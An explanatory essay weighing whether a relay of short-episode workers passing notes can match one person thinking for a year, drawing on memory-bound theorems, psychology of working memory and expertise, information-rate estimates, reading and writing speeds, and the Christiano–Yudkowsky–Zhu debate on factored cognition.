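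A panel has n switches, some of which are secretly wired to a lamp. The lamp lights when an odd number of the wired switches are up. Each worker sees one random setting of the switches and whether the lamp is on, and the relay has to find out which switches are wired. With three switches, for example, the lamp might be on when only 1 and 2 are up, off when only 2 and 3 are up, and off when all three are up. Switch 3 must be wired, because raising it when 1 and 2 are already up turns the lamp off. Switch 2 must then be wired too, because the lamp is off when only 2 and 3 are up. Switch 1 isn't wired, because the lamp is on when only 1 and 2 are up.

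The usual method, Gaussian elimination, combines examples in this way until only the answer remains. It needs only slightly more than n examples, but the workers must keep what they learned from all of them. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) puts the memory required at (n + 1)² bits, or about a million bits for 1,000 switches. At the other extreme, the workers can keep a single guess about the wiring and switch to the next whenever an example contradicts it. This takes little more than n bits, but with 1,000 switches there are more than 10³⁰⁰ guesses to try.

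Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that there is no good compromise between these two methods. Any relay with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For 1,000 switches, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or two and a half typed pages. A tidier version of Gaussian elimination needs about n²/4 bits, which is 250,000, so the true requirement is between these two figures. Raz does not calculate the exponential growth rate, so his theorem doesn't give a definite number of examples for a panel of this size.

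Raz's proof compares the number of possible notes with the chance of reaching a useful one, meaning one that narrows down the wiring a great deal. A relay with less than n²/25 bits has fewer than 2 to the power n²/25 possible notes. To reach any particular useful note, the workers need many examples that happen to fit it, and each such coincidence is exponentially unlikely. The probability that all of them occur is about 2 to the power of minus some multiple of n². Even added up over all the useful notes, this probability is so small that the relay will almost certainly reach none of them in a reasonable number of examples. Raz first proved this for notes that describe the remaining possibilities in a simple form, then extended the argument to notes in any code, which was harder.

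The final answer to the puzzle takes only 1,000 bits, one for each switch, so it fits into 125 characters. But every practical way of reaching it needs notes at least forty times longer along the way. The length of the answer therefore seriously understates how much the workers had to pass on.

### The plan and the source material

Most of the difference between these results comes from whether the workers know in advance how the work will go, and therefore which information they will need, and whether they can go back to the source material.

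| | The source material stays on file | The source material passes by once |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan is known in advance** | Votes: five possible messages, but at least a million episodes by Barrington's method | Votes: a 10-bit count. Wiring of 1,000 switches: at least 40,000 bits |
| **What matters becomes clear only later** | One fact out of 1,000: no record of the facts, because the next worker can look it up | One fact out of 1,000: at least 531 bits for 90% reliability |

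Raz attributes the strength of his result to the fact that his learner can't see an old example again unless it has stored it. In most of complexity theory, by contrast, the input stays available and doesn't count as memory, and researchers have found only weak lower limits in that setting. Raz points out that nobody has even proved that a computer with a tiny memory sometimes needs time proportional to the square of the length of its input. Short notes may still sometimes be inadequate when workers can reread the input, but nobody has been able to prove it.

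A short note is not enough to solve the switch problem even if the learner goes through the same examples twice. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes Garg, Raz and Tal's result for such learners. If the memory grows more slowly than n¹·⁵, the number of examples must still grow exponentially with √n. This limit is weaker than the one for a single pass.

In practice, a relay should keep everything. Raz's limit applies to all the memory that survives an episode, including the workspace. If the workers file every example, a workspace of a million bits, roughly 60 pages, is enough for the 1,000 switches. A few dozen bits in the note are then enough to identify which rows of the table to combine next. This works because Gaussian elimination is a fixed procedure, so a worker who sees two rows at a time still knows what to do with them.

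### From theorems to people

The long thinker's memory is limited too. She couldn't remember a thousand random switch settings, so she would write them in a table, and the relay could do the same. The theorems count against the relay only where she remembers more than the next worker can learn from the notes. Whether that happens depends partly on how much a person retains, which researchers have estimated only roughly.

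The facts in the INDEX problem are also much less predictable than most real ones. Suppose that anyone with a general knowledge of charities could guess each of the 1,000 facts correctly nine times out of ten. The second worker would then reach 90% reliability with no note at all. Workers who share a language, an education and common sense can leave out whatever their successors would guess correctly, and copies of one person share even more. But months of original work are likely to produce many results that a successor wouldn't guess, and the notes have to record those.

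The results in favour of short notes show only that a suitable note exists. They assume workers who never misread a symbol and can follow a code that looks like nonsense. People need readable notes, and a page of readable English holds much less than 16,000 bits of new information.

A relay's goal also affects whether it is closer to the vote count or to the INDEX problem. If the workers only have to perform as well as the long thinker, they can choose any method, including a slow one that uses only information they can foresee needing. If they have to emulate her faithfully, the relay is closer to the INDEX problem, because she usually can't tell in advance which half-noticed detail will matter, and so is in much the same position as the first worker in that problem.

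The kind of research that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about doesn't meet either condition very well. The plan changes during the work, and the relay can store only part of the source material. For example, it can keep every report that the long thinker read about a charity, but not a doubt about the figures that she never wrote down.

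## What does a thinker know that the notes leave out?

When a worker's episode ends, any doubts she didn't write down disappear with her. So do the few ideas she has in mind, her memory of where everything in the work fits, the skill she has gained, and her feeling about what to try next. These range from easy to nearly impossible to write down.

### The few things in mind at once

Working memory is the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Psychologists measure it in chunks, which are whatever the person treats as single units, so the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 may be four chunks or one date. In 1956 George Miller estimated the limit at about seven chunks, though he meant the number partly as a rhetorical device. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that there is a real limit, but a lower one, averaging about four. His *The Magical Mystery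 Four* (2010) gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. Without rehearsal, the items are lost in about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, but all of these estimates are small.

One of the donors' workers might have four things in mind: the price of a malaria net, the name of a charity that buys them, a suspicion that the charity's price is two years old, and a plan to check it. She can easily fit all four into a two-line note before she leaves.

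It takes her longer to write down what the items stand for. *One Minute Every Moment*, an essay on working memory, explains why counting bits is misleading here. Seven random digits come to about 23 bits and seven random letters to about 33, yet Miller's estimate of seven chunks covers both. People store items in their own codes, which suit ordinary life better than laboratory tests, so a single chunk can be the name of something very large. "The Leeds grant" may be one item to a worker who spent last spring on it, and those three words remind her of the budget, the quarrel over it and the reason the grant failed. In a note, they would be a pointer to her own long-term memory, useful only to someone with the same memories.

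### What experts store as they work

Experts seem to keep far more than four things available while they work. To explain this, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that skilled people store new information in long-term memory as they go, quickly enough to use it almost like working memory. They called this long-term working memory. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma (2006), in *Surviving task interruptions*, cite an expert waiter who could recall a whole day's orders almost without error, and blindfold chess players who have to remember up to ten games at once.

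The theory relies on what Ericsson and Kintsch call a retrieval structure. An expert has learned a system of cues for the material of her field, and she attaches each new piece of information to one of them and to other pieces she already has. Later the cue brings back that information, and the links bring back the related pieces. Gobet, a psychologist who tested the theory on chess players' memory, distinguishes these structures from a second mechanism they proposed, in which experts elaborate patterns and schemas already in their long-term memory. A fresh copy of an expert would have the cues and schemas but nothing that the expert had attached to them since the work began.

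Oulasvirta and Saariluoma tested how well such memories survive an interruption. Participants read an explanatory text, stopped for 30 seconds to do an interactive task, and then went on reading. Short-term traces should last only about 30 seconds without rehearsal, so anything the readers still knew had to be stored in some other way. In the first three experiments, the interruptions did no measurable harm to memory of the text, however difficult or intense the task was. Readers remembered less after an interruption only in the fourth, where the text appeared about as fast as people could store it.

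This is very encouraging for one person who stops and starts, but nearly the opposite for a relay, because the readers recovered from the break using long-term memory, which a relay discards. A worker's successor has at most the cues, which are useless without the memories they would retrieve.

Some retrieval structures, however, are easy to write down. The waiter's orders would fit on a pad, and any other waiter could serve from it. One line of notation records a whole chess position, but not the player's sense of which pawn is about to become weak. The nearest equivalent in research would be a map that lists what the workers have found, where it is and which findings bear on which others. According to the theory, experts can also foresee what they will need to retrieve and index it for that use, but only if they have experience with the task. A worker ten minutes into an unfamiliar question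 has very little such experience, so her map may well be organised around the wrong things.

### Skills that the work itself teaches

Written notes can't transfer a skill. Wei Dai argues that even copies of a skilled person can't use her skill if none of them sees the kind of material she practised on. The risk is greatest in the versions of the scheme, mentioned by Christiano in the comments under Eliezer's post, that give each worker fewer than 100 bits of input.

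A scientist might need to hold an entire hypothesis in her head before she can use her training to judge it. If so, a scientist who gets only one clause at a time can't use that training, much as a wine taster can't use her palate on a list of molecules.

This argument applies less to a relay than to a tree of workers who each see 100 bits. A ten-minute worker can read a full page, which can hold many hypotheses, so a relay of trained scientists could use most of the training they arrived with. Skills that develop during the work are a separate problem. Suppose the long thinker reads 300 charity reports over a year and becomes very good at recognising a doctored one. In the relay, 300 different people read one report each, so whoever reads report 301 has not developed that skill.

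Christiano was content for workers to rebuild a lost skill from scratch because he wanted his scheme to produce a good policy, a rule for turning data into behaviour, and did not need the workers to carry knowledge about the world in their heads. The policy could have access to all the data it needed. This works only if people who had never practised the task would still be "universal" in some appropriate sense, and Christiano left open whether they are.

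Rebuilding the skill would be enough for someone who wants equal performance and has plenty of time. The workers might go back through the 300 reports and write a checklist of warning signs, such as totals that are too round or photographs that appear in reports from two countries. The checklist could be better than the long thinker's judgment, but somebody has to discover which signs belong on it. The long thinker could help by sorting the reports into good and bad, even if she couldn't say how she did it. The workers in the relay have no such person to ask unless they recruit someone who already has the skill.

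### Ramanujan's answers

In a podcast quoted in the essay *Intuition*, Rohin Shah described what many people regard as the hardest case. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan would hear a very difficult problem and immediately give the answer. When people asked him how, he said he had asked himself what the answer should be, thought it should be a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. Shah said this doesn't sound like something one could decompose.

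*Intuition* argues that intuition is not a separate faculty. A person catching a ball works out where it will land without knowing how, yet nobody calls that a flash of genius. A mathematician may feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. From then on she cites the proof, although it can't be why she first believed the conjecture. The essay concludes that people say "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, and that the word gives no information about how they reached it.

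If so, Ramanujan was doing the same kind of thinking as everybody else. But the essay does not treat this as a defence of factored cognition, because it would mean that nearly all thinking happens out of sight, including simple multiplication. Everyone has a set of mental operations whose steps they can't see. The essay calls these primitives, a term it takes from the writer TurnTrout. A chess professional has primitives for judging positions, and Ramanujan had one that suggested continued fractions. Since nobody can take a primitive apart, a scheme of short episodes has to either use the primitives its people already have or help them develop new ones.

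Developing new primitives usually takes long experience as well as talent. *Intuition* cites the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field, though it doubts the figure is literally true. If those hours were split into 60,000 ten-minute episodes, no worker would have more than ten minutes of practice. *Intuition* accepts that workers will learn some small things within an episode, but concludes that short episodes rule out a large class of primitives that one person could acquire by thinking for a long time. Starting with experts would provide a respectable library of primitives, but it could not grow much after that.

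Ramanujan is a less awkward example for the relay than he appears to be. His answer came in seconds, so it would fit into one episode, and every copy of him would start with the same ability. The note would only have to contain the continued fraction. But the relay could not reproduce the years in which he developed that ability, so how much it loses depends on whether experts in the problem already exist. A relay of good structural engineers designing an ordinary bridge might lose very little. A relay that had to found a new branch of mathematics would need skills that nobody has when it starts, a situation Yudkowsky tried to describe with his example of workers who must invent methods built on calculus.

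### Hunches and doubts

A hunch seems easier to pass on than a skill, since a worker can state it in a note. Writing "I don't trust this charity's figures, perhaps 60% sure" takes a few seconds and may keep the next worker from relying on them. The relay's designers could require every note to include a few lines of suspicions and half-formed ideas.

From a number like this, the next worker learns how strong the doubt is but not the reasons for it. Suppose he finds out that the charity changed its accountant last year. The first worker might have recognised at once that this was what had bothered her, because the later accounts were in a different style. The next worker has no reason to connect the change of accountant with the 60% doubt, so he doesn't know whether it should raise the doubt or settle it. A worker can also have a doubt without noticing it, and just read the next page of the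 accounts a little more slowly.

It's hard to tell how much unwritten thought of this sort there is. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people overestimate it. Many people believe their inner life is much richer than anything they could express in real time. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion", after Elon Musk's complaint that fingers are too slow to communicate what is in his head. In their explanation, a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so she feels as if she could have them all at once, though in practice she has them one at a time.

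They may be right about the feeling, but a state in the relay's sense includes what a thinker would do in situations that have not come up yet. If any of a thousand facts might turn up tomorrow, a faithful successor must be ready to react to each as the long thinker would, even though only one will appear. This resembles the INDEX problem, where the note had to cover every fact because nobody knew which one would matter. So a person who thinks one thing at a time can still have a lot to hand over.

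### How many bits an hour of thinking adds

Psychologists have made two rough measurements of its size. For the older one, Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information an adult retains, partly from the rates at which people take in and lose long-term memories. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the experiments that Landauer reviewed. Participants read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions. The experimenters often gave the same test to people who had never seen the material, and counted only the difference between the groups as memory.

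For example, suppose that people who haven't read a text can only guess at a hundred true/false questions about it, while people who read it for one minute get 90 right. By the formula for the INDEX problem, each answer is worth about 0.53 bits, so each reader retained about 53 bits, or a little less than one per second. In all the real experiments, people retained close to two bits per second, whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. Merkle calculates that this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes.

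Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. He also notes that Landauer did not measure working memory or what a person acquires by learning to ride a bicycle, so the figure leaves out skills, which are among the things hardest to pass through a relay. Landauer titled a follow-up article *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The participants were also learning material that somebody else had prepared, so the experiments do not measure how much people retain of their own conclusions.

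Zheng and Meister measured behaviour instead. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives ten bits per second. Very different activities give similar rates. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion blindfolded solver who inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds took in roughly 12 bits per second. Top players of the computer game StarCraft manage about 10. The survey's rates run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits up to 50 for recognising objects, with reading English at 28 to 45, so ten is a round number in the middle of a fairly wide range.

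*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines this rate as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove per second. When someone types, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking does not. The rate therefore measures how quickly people choose between outcomes, not how much goes on in the brain while they choose. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, made a related criticism when The New York Times (2024) asked him about the study. He found the case for conscious tasks "airtight", but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Leaving out processes like walking matters little for a relay, since the next worker can walk too.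 It would matter if some of the unconscious processing concerned the problem, as a trained ability to spot doctored accounts presumably does.

Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word, so a page of 500 words has about 2,500 characters. At one bit per character, the page holds about 2,500 bits, compared with 16,000 for a page of arbitrary symbols.

| Time spent thinking | At 2 bits per second | At 10 bits per second |
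|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 1,200 bits, half a page | 6,000 bits, 2.4 pages |
| One hour | 7,200 bits, 2.9 pages | 36,000 bits, 14 pages |
| Eight-hour day | 57,600 bits, 23 pages | 288,000 bits, 115 pages |
| Working year of 2,000 hours | 14.4 million bits, 5,760 pages | 72 million bits, 28,800 pages |

At Landauer's rate, one worker could fit everything she will remember from a ten-minute episode into half a page, if she could put it into words. At the higher rate, she would need two or three pages. The long thinker's whole year comes to between 5,760 and 28,800 pages, or at most nine megabytes, which any computer can store, and she would forget some of it before the year ended.

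There is room to store the notes, and one note can be long enough for a single short episode, but choosing what to read gets harder as the number of episodes grows. After a year, a worker who reads one page sees at most 1/5,760 of what the long thinker would have learned, and someone must have chosen that page for her. The long thinker rarely makes this choice deliberately, because the relevant memory usually comes to mind when something reminds her of it.

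### Choosing, and rebuilding from what was chosen

The table also assumes that a reader can use every bit she takes in. One of Zheng and Meister's own examples shows why that can be wrong. Experimenters raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, and the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex partly adapted. Lines in the natural world span 180 degrees of orientation, but the kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Even if the kittens learned this perfectly, Zheng and Meister calculate, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2.2 bits. Zheng and Meister use the example to argue that unconscious learning takes in little information. But those two bits, which amount to "mostly vertical", wouldn't be enough to give another kitten the same visual cortex, because it would still have to spend weeks among the stripes.

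Pure thought is an even more extreme case. Suppose a copy of the long thinker spends an hour with her eyes shut, working on a proof. If chance plays no part, everything in her mind at the end follows from what was there at the beginning. The next copy starts from the same state and could get to the same result by thinking for an hour herself, so the first copy's notes would give her no new information, measured in bits. But if the first copy left no notes for that reason, every later copy would repeat the same hour of work, and the relay would never get past it.

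In such a case, a note is useful to the extent that it saves the next copy work. If the first copy spends an hour finding a proof, she can write it down, and her successor can check it in five minutes. But if she spends the hour getting used to a strange geometrical object, she may have nothing to write that would save her successor the hour. The two notes could be the same length and take the same amount of thought to produce, but a reader could rebuild the result much faster from the first. Measuring the notes in bits doesn't capture this difference.

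A copy of the writer can rebuild much more from a note than a stranger can, because the copy has the same schooling, favourite examples and private abbreviations. A copy who remembers Leeds would learn a great deal from "Same trick as the Leeds grant", while a stranger would need a page of explanation. Experiments in which strangers pass notes to one another therefore probably understate how well a relay of copies would work.

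The advantage covers only what the writer knew before the relay began. Every copy starts from those same memories, so an abbreviation that worker 300 invents means nothing to worker 301 unless the note defines it. The long thinker's private vocabulary grows as she works, and after a year one phrase may be enough to remind her of a month's reasoning. The copies have to spell out that reasoning, or keep a glossary and read the entries they need in each episode.

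### A compiler team with full documentation

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described a group that had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. It worked very well. A second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language on a different computer. They received the complete annotated program and much written discussion of its design, and they could ask the first group for advice.

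The second group proposed ways to extend the compiler, and the first group reviewed them. In several important cases, the proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the simplicity of the design. The first group saw this at once and could suggest easy solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without the first group's guidance. About ten years on, Naur found that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of every sort had made it useless.

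Naur concluded that programmers who build a program also build what he called a theory of it. The theory lets them explain why each part is as it is and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He held that no one can recover the theory from documentation alone, and that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few cases with no comparison group. The newcomers may have been weaker programmers, or in more of a hurry. They were also strangers to the authors, so a team of copies might have done better. The case still bears on the relay in a way that the bit counts do not, because the second group had the information they needed on the page, and months rather than minutes to read it, but failed to recognise when it applied.

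If a relay's goal is equal performance, gaps in understanding might not matter at first, because patches often work. In Naur's case, the damage appeared over years, as each programmer added something reasonable to a design he only partly understood. A relay is worryingly similar, because it too is a long succession of people adding to work they only partly understand.

### A man who lived by his notes

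A person with amnesia who reads his own notes is a better model of copies than strangers reading each other's documents. *Coping with Amnesia* (Barbara Wilson and colleagues, 1997) described J.C., who was a law student when a brain haemorrhage left him unable to remember new events for more than a short time. Over the years he developed an elaborate system that included an alarm watch, a dictation machine and a diary. The watch prompted him, he recorded events as they happened, and he later transferred what mattered into written records. With this system he lived on his own and earned a living.

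J.C.'s case is fairly strong evidence that notes can keep a complicated sequence of actions going for years despite gaps in the person's memory. He had the advantages of a copy, since he wrote the notes he read and still had everything he had learned before his illness, including his own shorthand. He also had time to improve his system, and a relay could do the same if its workers were allowed to revise the instructions for writing notes.

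But managing his daily life was different from working on a research problem. People can foresee most of what they'll need to remember to get through the week, such as appointments, payments and who promised what. These are similar to the vote count, where a short record is enough because everyone knows in advance what matters. People with amnesia can also often keep learning practical skills even when they don't remember the lessons, which a relay's workers can't do from one episode to the next. We can't tell from J.C.'s case whether he could have developed a new theory from his diary.

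### Programmers returning to their code

Interrupted programmers lie somewhere in between, because they do intellectual work and return to it with their memory intact. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 86 programmers and surveyed another 414. Programmers started editing again within a minute in only about a tenth of the sessions, and they started without first visiting other places in the code in only 7%.

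Part of the delay can come after a person returns to work. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma cite office workers who took 25 minutes on average to get back to an interrupted task, but that figure includes whatever they did in between. Parnin and Rugaber's programmers were already back at work, looking through the program to recover what they had been doing. Some had left themselves reminders, including deliberate errors that would stop the program from compiling until they dealt with the unfinished part.

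We can't tell from the recordings how much of the looking was recovery and how much was ordinary work on the next step, since a programmer may need to read three files before editing a fourth even without an interruption. But if most of it was recovery, people who had written the code themselves and still remembered writing it usually needed more than a minute to get back into it, and they did so mainly by looking at the code again. A relay should therefore give its workers the material along with the note, and the note can often be a short guide to which parts to open first. A worker who remembers nothing will need longer than these programmers did, and that time comes out of her ten minutes.

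## How long must each episode be?

An episode has to be long enough for the worker to read the last note, think, and write the next one. Let T be its length in minutes, R the number of words she reads and W the number she writes. Then

useful time = T − R/r − W/w,

where r and w are her reading and writing speeds in words per minute.

### Reading and writing speeds

*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies of silent reading with 18,573 participants. Its estimate for English non-fiction is 238 words per minute, and most adults fall between 175 and 300.

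People compose text far more slowly than they read it. *Cool stuff and UX resources* (Bailey) reports a 1999 experiment in which computer users copied text at 33 words per minute but composed it at 19. *The KLiCKe Corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025) gives almost the same speed for a much larger group. Its 4,992 American adults pressed an average of 3,365 keys in 26.4 minutes while writing an argumentative essay, which is about 21 words per minute at six keystrokes a word, before subtracting deleted text.

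Suppose a worker reads a 1,000-word note at 238 words per minute and adds 100 words at 20 words per minute. Reading takes her 4.2 minutes and writing takes 5, which leaves 48 seconds in a ten-minute episode.

That slightly undercounts her useful time, because people also think while they write. Copying out 100 words would take about three minutes, so she spends roughly two of her five minutes of writing deciding what to say. If those two minutes count as useful, she has nearly three in total.

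But 238 words per minute is only an average. Someone who reads at 175 would run out of time before she finished writing, and someone who reads at 300 would have 1 minute 40 seconds left. Careful reading is also slower. Brysbaert cites estimates by Carver, a reading researcher, of 200 words per minute for people who expect a multiple-choice test and 138 for people who have to recall the text. At 200, our worker has no time left. Carver's estimate for ordinary reading was 300, well above the average in Brysbaert's review, so his slower figures may also be too high.

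Writing faster would leave the worker more time. In *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2014), participants invented short messages and typed them at 38 to 50 words per minute. At 48 words per minute, the worker would have 3.7 minutes left. But these were one-line messages to friends, and timing began at the first keystroke, after the writer had thought of something to say. Dictation might also save time. In *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020), people composed a sentence in 29% less time by speaking than by typing, although they took about 11 seconds to prepare a spoken sentence and 5 to prepare a typed one. The same saving on 100 words would give the worker about another minute and a half.

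A longer episode makes far more difference than any of this:

| Length of episode | Useful time after reading 1,000 words and writing 100 | Share of the episode | Words she could read if she did nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 seconds | 8% | 2,380 |
| 30 minutes | 21 minutes | 69% | 7,140 |
| 1 hour | 51 minutes | 85% | 14,280 |
| 8-hour day | 7 hours 51 minutes | 98% | 114,240 |
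| 40-hour week | 39 hours 51 minutes | 99.6% | 571,200 |

### When the note keeps growing

The table makes the longer episodes look better than they are, because someone who works for a day will have more than 100 words to pass on, and the note grows as the work goes on. Suppose each ten-minute worker adds 100 words and has to read everything written before her. The first worker has five minutes to think, and each later worker has 25 seconds less than the one before. The twelfth has 23 seconds, and the thirteenth can't read the note and write 100 words in ten minutes. The donors' planned 24-hour relay would stall after two hours, with a total of 32 minutes spent thinking.

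If each worker has an eight-hour day and adds 1,000 words, the relay lasts for 103 workers. Together they have about 370 hours to think, less than a fifth of the long thinker's working year. If each worker instead has a week and adds 2,000 words, the relay would pass 2,000 hours of thinking in the 59th week and stall after the 274th. These totals are generous because they count an hour of a newcomer's thinking as equal to an hour of the long thinker's.

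Slate Star Codex's *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story about a guild of alchemists, describes the same limit in terms of human lifetimes. Each scholar lives for 70 years and can learn in one year what took his predecessors ten years to discover, but he has to master all of it before he can add anything. The first scholar leaves 70 years of research. The second learns it in seven years, works for another 63 and leaves 133. If Kₙ is the total after n scholars, then

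Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ + (70 − Kₙ/10).

The accumulated research approaches 700 years' worth but never reaches it, because learning that much would take a whole lifetime. The fiftieth scholar has about five months for research before he dies.

In general, the ceiling on a relay's work is c × T, where c is how many times faster people learn something than discover it, and T is the length of each episode. With c = 10, the ceiling is 100 minutes of work for ten-minute workers and 400 hours for one-week workers. To match a year of 2,000 hours, c would have to be more than 50 for one-week workers, more than 250 for one-day workers, and more than 12,000 for ten-minute workers.

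A value of 50 for c is easy to believe for some kinds of work. A year of failed experiments, for example, may reduce to a page saying what doesn't work and why. But c is close to 1 for a skill that people can learn only by practising it. The alchemist in the story makes this point by asking a visiting soldier who knows Caesar's histories almost by heart why he isn't as good a general as Caesar.

The alchemist also admits that real architecture doesn't obey his formula. An architect can make discoveries without mastering the whole field, and one architect can study walls while another studies windows. The ceiling applies only in fields where everyone must master everything before making discoveries.

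### A week or ten minutes?

A programmer proposed playing relays as a team game, with ten minutes for each player. He thought that ten seconds each would be impossible and that two weeks each would be quite a bit easier. Reading and writing speeds support his claim about ten seconds, which is long enough to read 40 words or write three. The serious disagreement is about lengths between ten seconds and two weeks.

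In the comments under Eliezer's post, Alex Zhu, who had written a guide to Christiano's research agenda, argued that some problems, such as working out how to upload a human mind to a computer, need at least a year of a competent scientist's general reasoning, however one divides them. Christiano asked whether he really meant that 100,000 scientists who worked for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist's year. Those weeks add up to about 2,000 working years. Christiano thought the uploading problem would divide quite well, since there are several approaches to consider, many constraints to check and a lot of observations to compare with each hypothesis. He could imagine exceptions for problems that require unusual creativity, or concepts that people have to handle by intuition.

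Zhu conceded the point about weeks. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could do what one scientist does in a week, even with about 42,000 times as many hours. He thought they could manage it only as "human transistors", workers who carry out the steps of a computation without understanding what it computes. He also thought half an hour was too short, though he said he wouldn't be too surprised to change his mind about ten minutes.

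For Zhu, the difference is whether each scientist can catch up. He guessed that a newcomer might need a day or two to learn what the others had found, even if it represented decades or centuries of reasoning, and would then have most of the week left. His argument depends heavily on that guess, for which he gave no evidence. A person can read about 230,000 words in two full days, or a couple of long books. The scientists all start with the same education, so the books would need to cover only new work, but centuries of it is a lot to fit into two books. The commenter who feared that each scientist would spend the whole week digesting earlier work had no measurements either.

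The two sides disagree about whether the relay can make progress at all, not just how efficient it is. If catching up leaves a tenth of each episode for new work, the relay is ten times slower, which Christiano would gladly accept. But if catching up takes the whole episode, nobody contributes anything, even if ten million scientists replace 100,000.

Even a day can be too short when the work requires long study. The workers in Eliezer's example know only arithmetic in the morning and can barely understand algebra by the evening. If the next discovery requires calculus, none of them will have time to make it unless somebody writes a textbook that teaches calculus in much less than a day. Eliezer doubted that workers limited to text messages would be good at writing such books.

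### Workers who only condense

One remedy is to have some workers do nothing but write better notes. The guild in Slate Star Codex's story has redactors, who turn each master's notes into a textbook that takes half as long to learn from. This raises the ceiling from 700 years to 1,400, the same as if everyone lived twice as long.

In the donors' relay, a condenser could take over when the note reaches 1,200 words. She would read it in five minutes and have time to write a replacement of about 100 words. Eleven more workers could then add to it before it needed condensing again, so only one episode in twelve would be spent on condensing.

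It would also lose most of the notes' content. If the condenser gives equal space to everything, the first twelve workers' 1,200 words shrink to 100 the first time, about eight the second time and less than one the third time, after just over six hours. This does no harm in a long sum with a running total, but the donors could easily lose their reason for ruling out the fifth cause.

Rewriting a note at half its length takes longer than rewriting it at a tenth, because people write about twelve times more slowly than they read. In ten minutes, someone can condense 1,080 words to 108, but can cut only about 340 words to half their length. Deleting sentences is much faster than rewriting, but it doesn't make the remaining ones any clearer.

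Condensing fails when the condenser can't understand the note within her own episode. The redactors in the story have the same problem as the students, since they can rewrite only what they have learned. People who have played a relay sometimes opened documents of ten pages, which would take about 21 minutes to read at 500 words a page. Several condensers could split a long document. For 10,000 words, ten could each reduce 1,000 words to 100, and an eleventh could read the resulting 1,000. But suppose page 2 says a net costs $2 and page 19 implies it costs $5. Nobody reads both pages, so if neither condenser thinks her figure is important, the contradiction disappears from the notes.

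The alchemists also train teachers, and teachers of teachers, because redaction is a skill that takes years to learn. Relay workers can't learn it in ten minutes. The organizers could recruit good editors from the start, but those editors would still have to guess what later workers will need.

### A stack of tasks

Workers can also avoid reading the whole note if it begins with a stack of pending tasks. Each worker does the task at the top and removes it, or replaces it with smaller tasks if it is too big. For the donors, the stack might start like this:

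1. Find out how much good $100,000 would do if spent on malaria nets, and write a two-sentence summary.
2. Do the same for deworming tablets.
3. Read both summaries and plan a donation to the better cause. If the plan fails, write down why and return to the summaries.

The worker who takes the first task doesn't need to know why the list contains deworming tablets. Instead, the person who writes the list has more work, because each task has to contain whatever the next worker needs to know. Writing four 30-word tasks takes six minutes. The worker on task 3 also has to compare summaries by two different people, who may use "fairly promising" and "excellent" to mean the same thing.

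A stack works well as long as work on the top task doesn't change the tasks below it. Suppose the first worker discovers that the government has begun giving away nets. That might make a dozen later tasks pointless, but she won't know unless she reads them. If the stack has 40 tasks of 30 words, reading it takes five minutes, as long as reading the 1,200-word note that stalled the relay. If she doesn't read it, her successors may spend two hours on tasks that no longer matter. When the stack runs out before anyone has an answer, somebody also has to read enough of the record to start again.

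### Subtasks that need no view of the whole

Some tasks need almost no background. For example, a worker can look up the price of a malaria net after reading one sentence, and her answer is a few words long. If a whole problem consisted of questions like this, episodes of a few minutes would be long enough.

Somebody still has to choose the questions and combine the answers. A worker who receives 100 answers of 20 words each needs 8.4 minutes just to read them. She can hand groups of answers to other workers and read only their conclusions, but this brings back the condenser's problem, because no one sees all the answers side by side.

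The programmer who proposed the relay game expected it to suit building an app's user interface, where the next step is often obvious and requires little knowledge of the rest. He guessed that working in ten-minute turns would slow him down by less than a factor of two, or by more if the previous programmer had a very different style. A slowdown of less than two means more than half of each episode is useful. This is plausible for such programming because most of what the worker writes is the product itself rather than overhead.

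His example of a task that is hard to divide was translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French, with internet access but no translation tools. He doubted that any number of copies of him could do it well in ten-minute turns. They could look up each word, but choosing the phrase a French person would use takes a feel for the language that none of them would have time to develop. He admitted that the example was unfair, since he would also need a long time to do it alone, and asked for examples of tasks that take one person an hour but are much harder when split into short turns.

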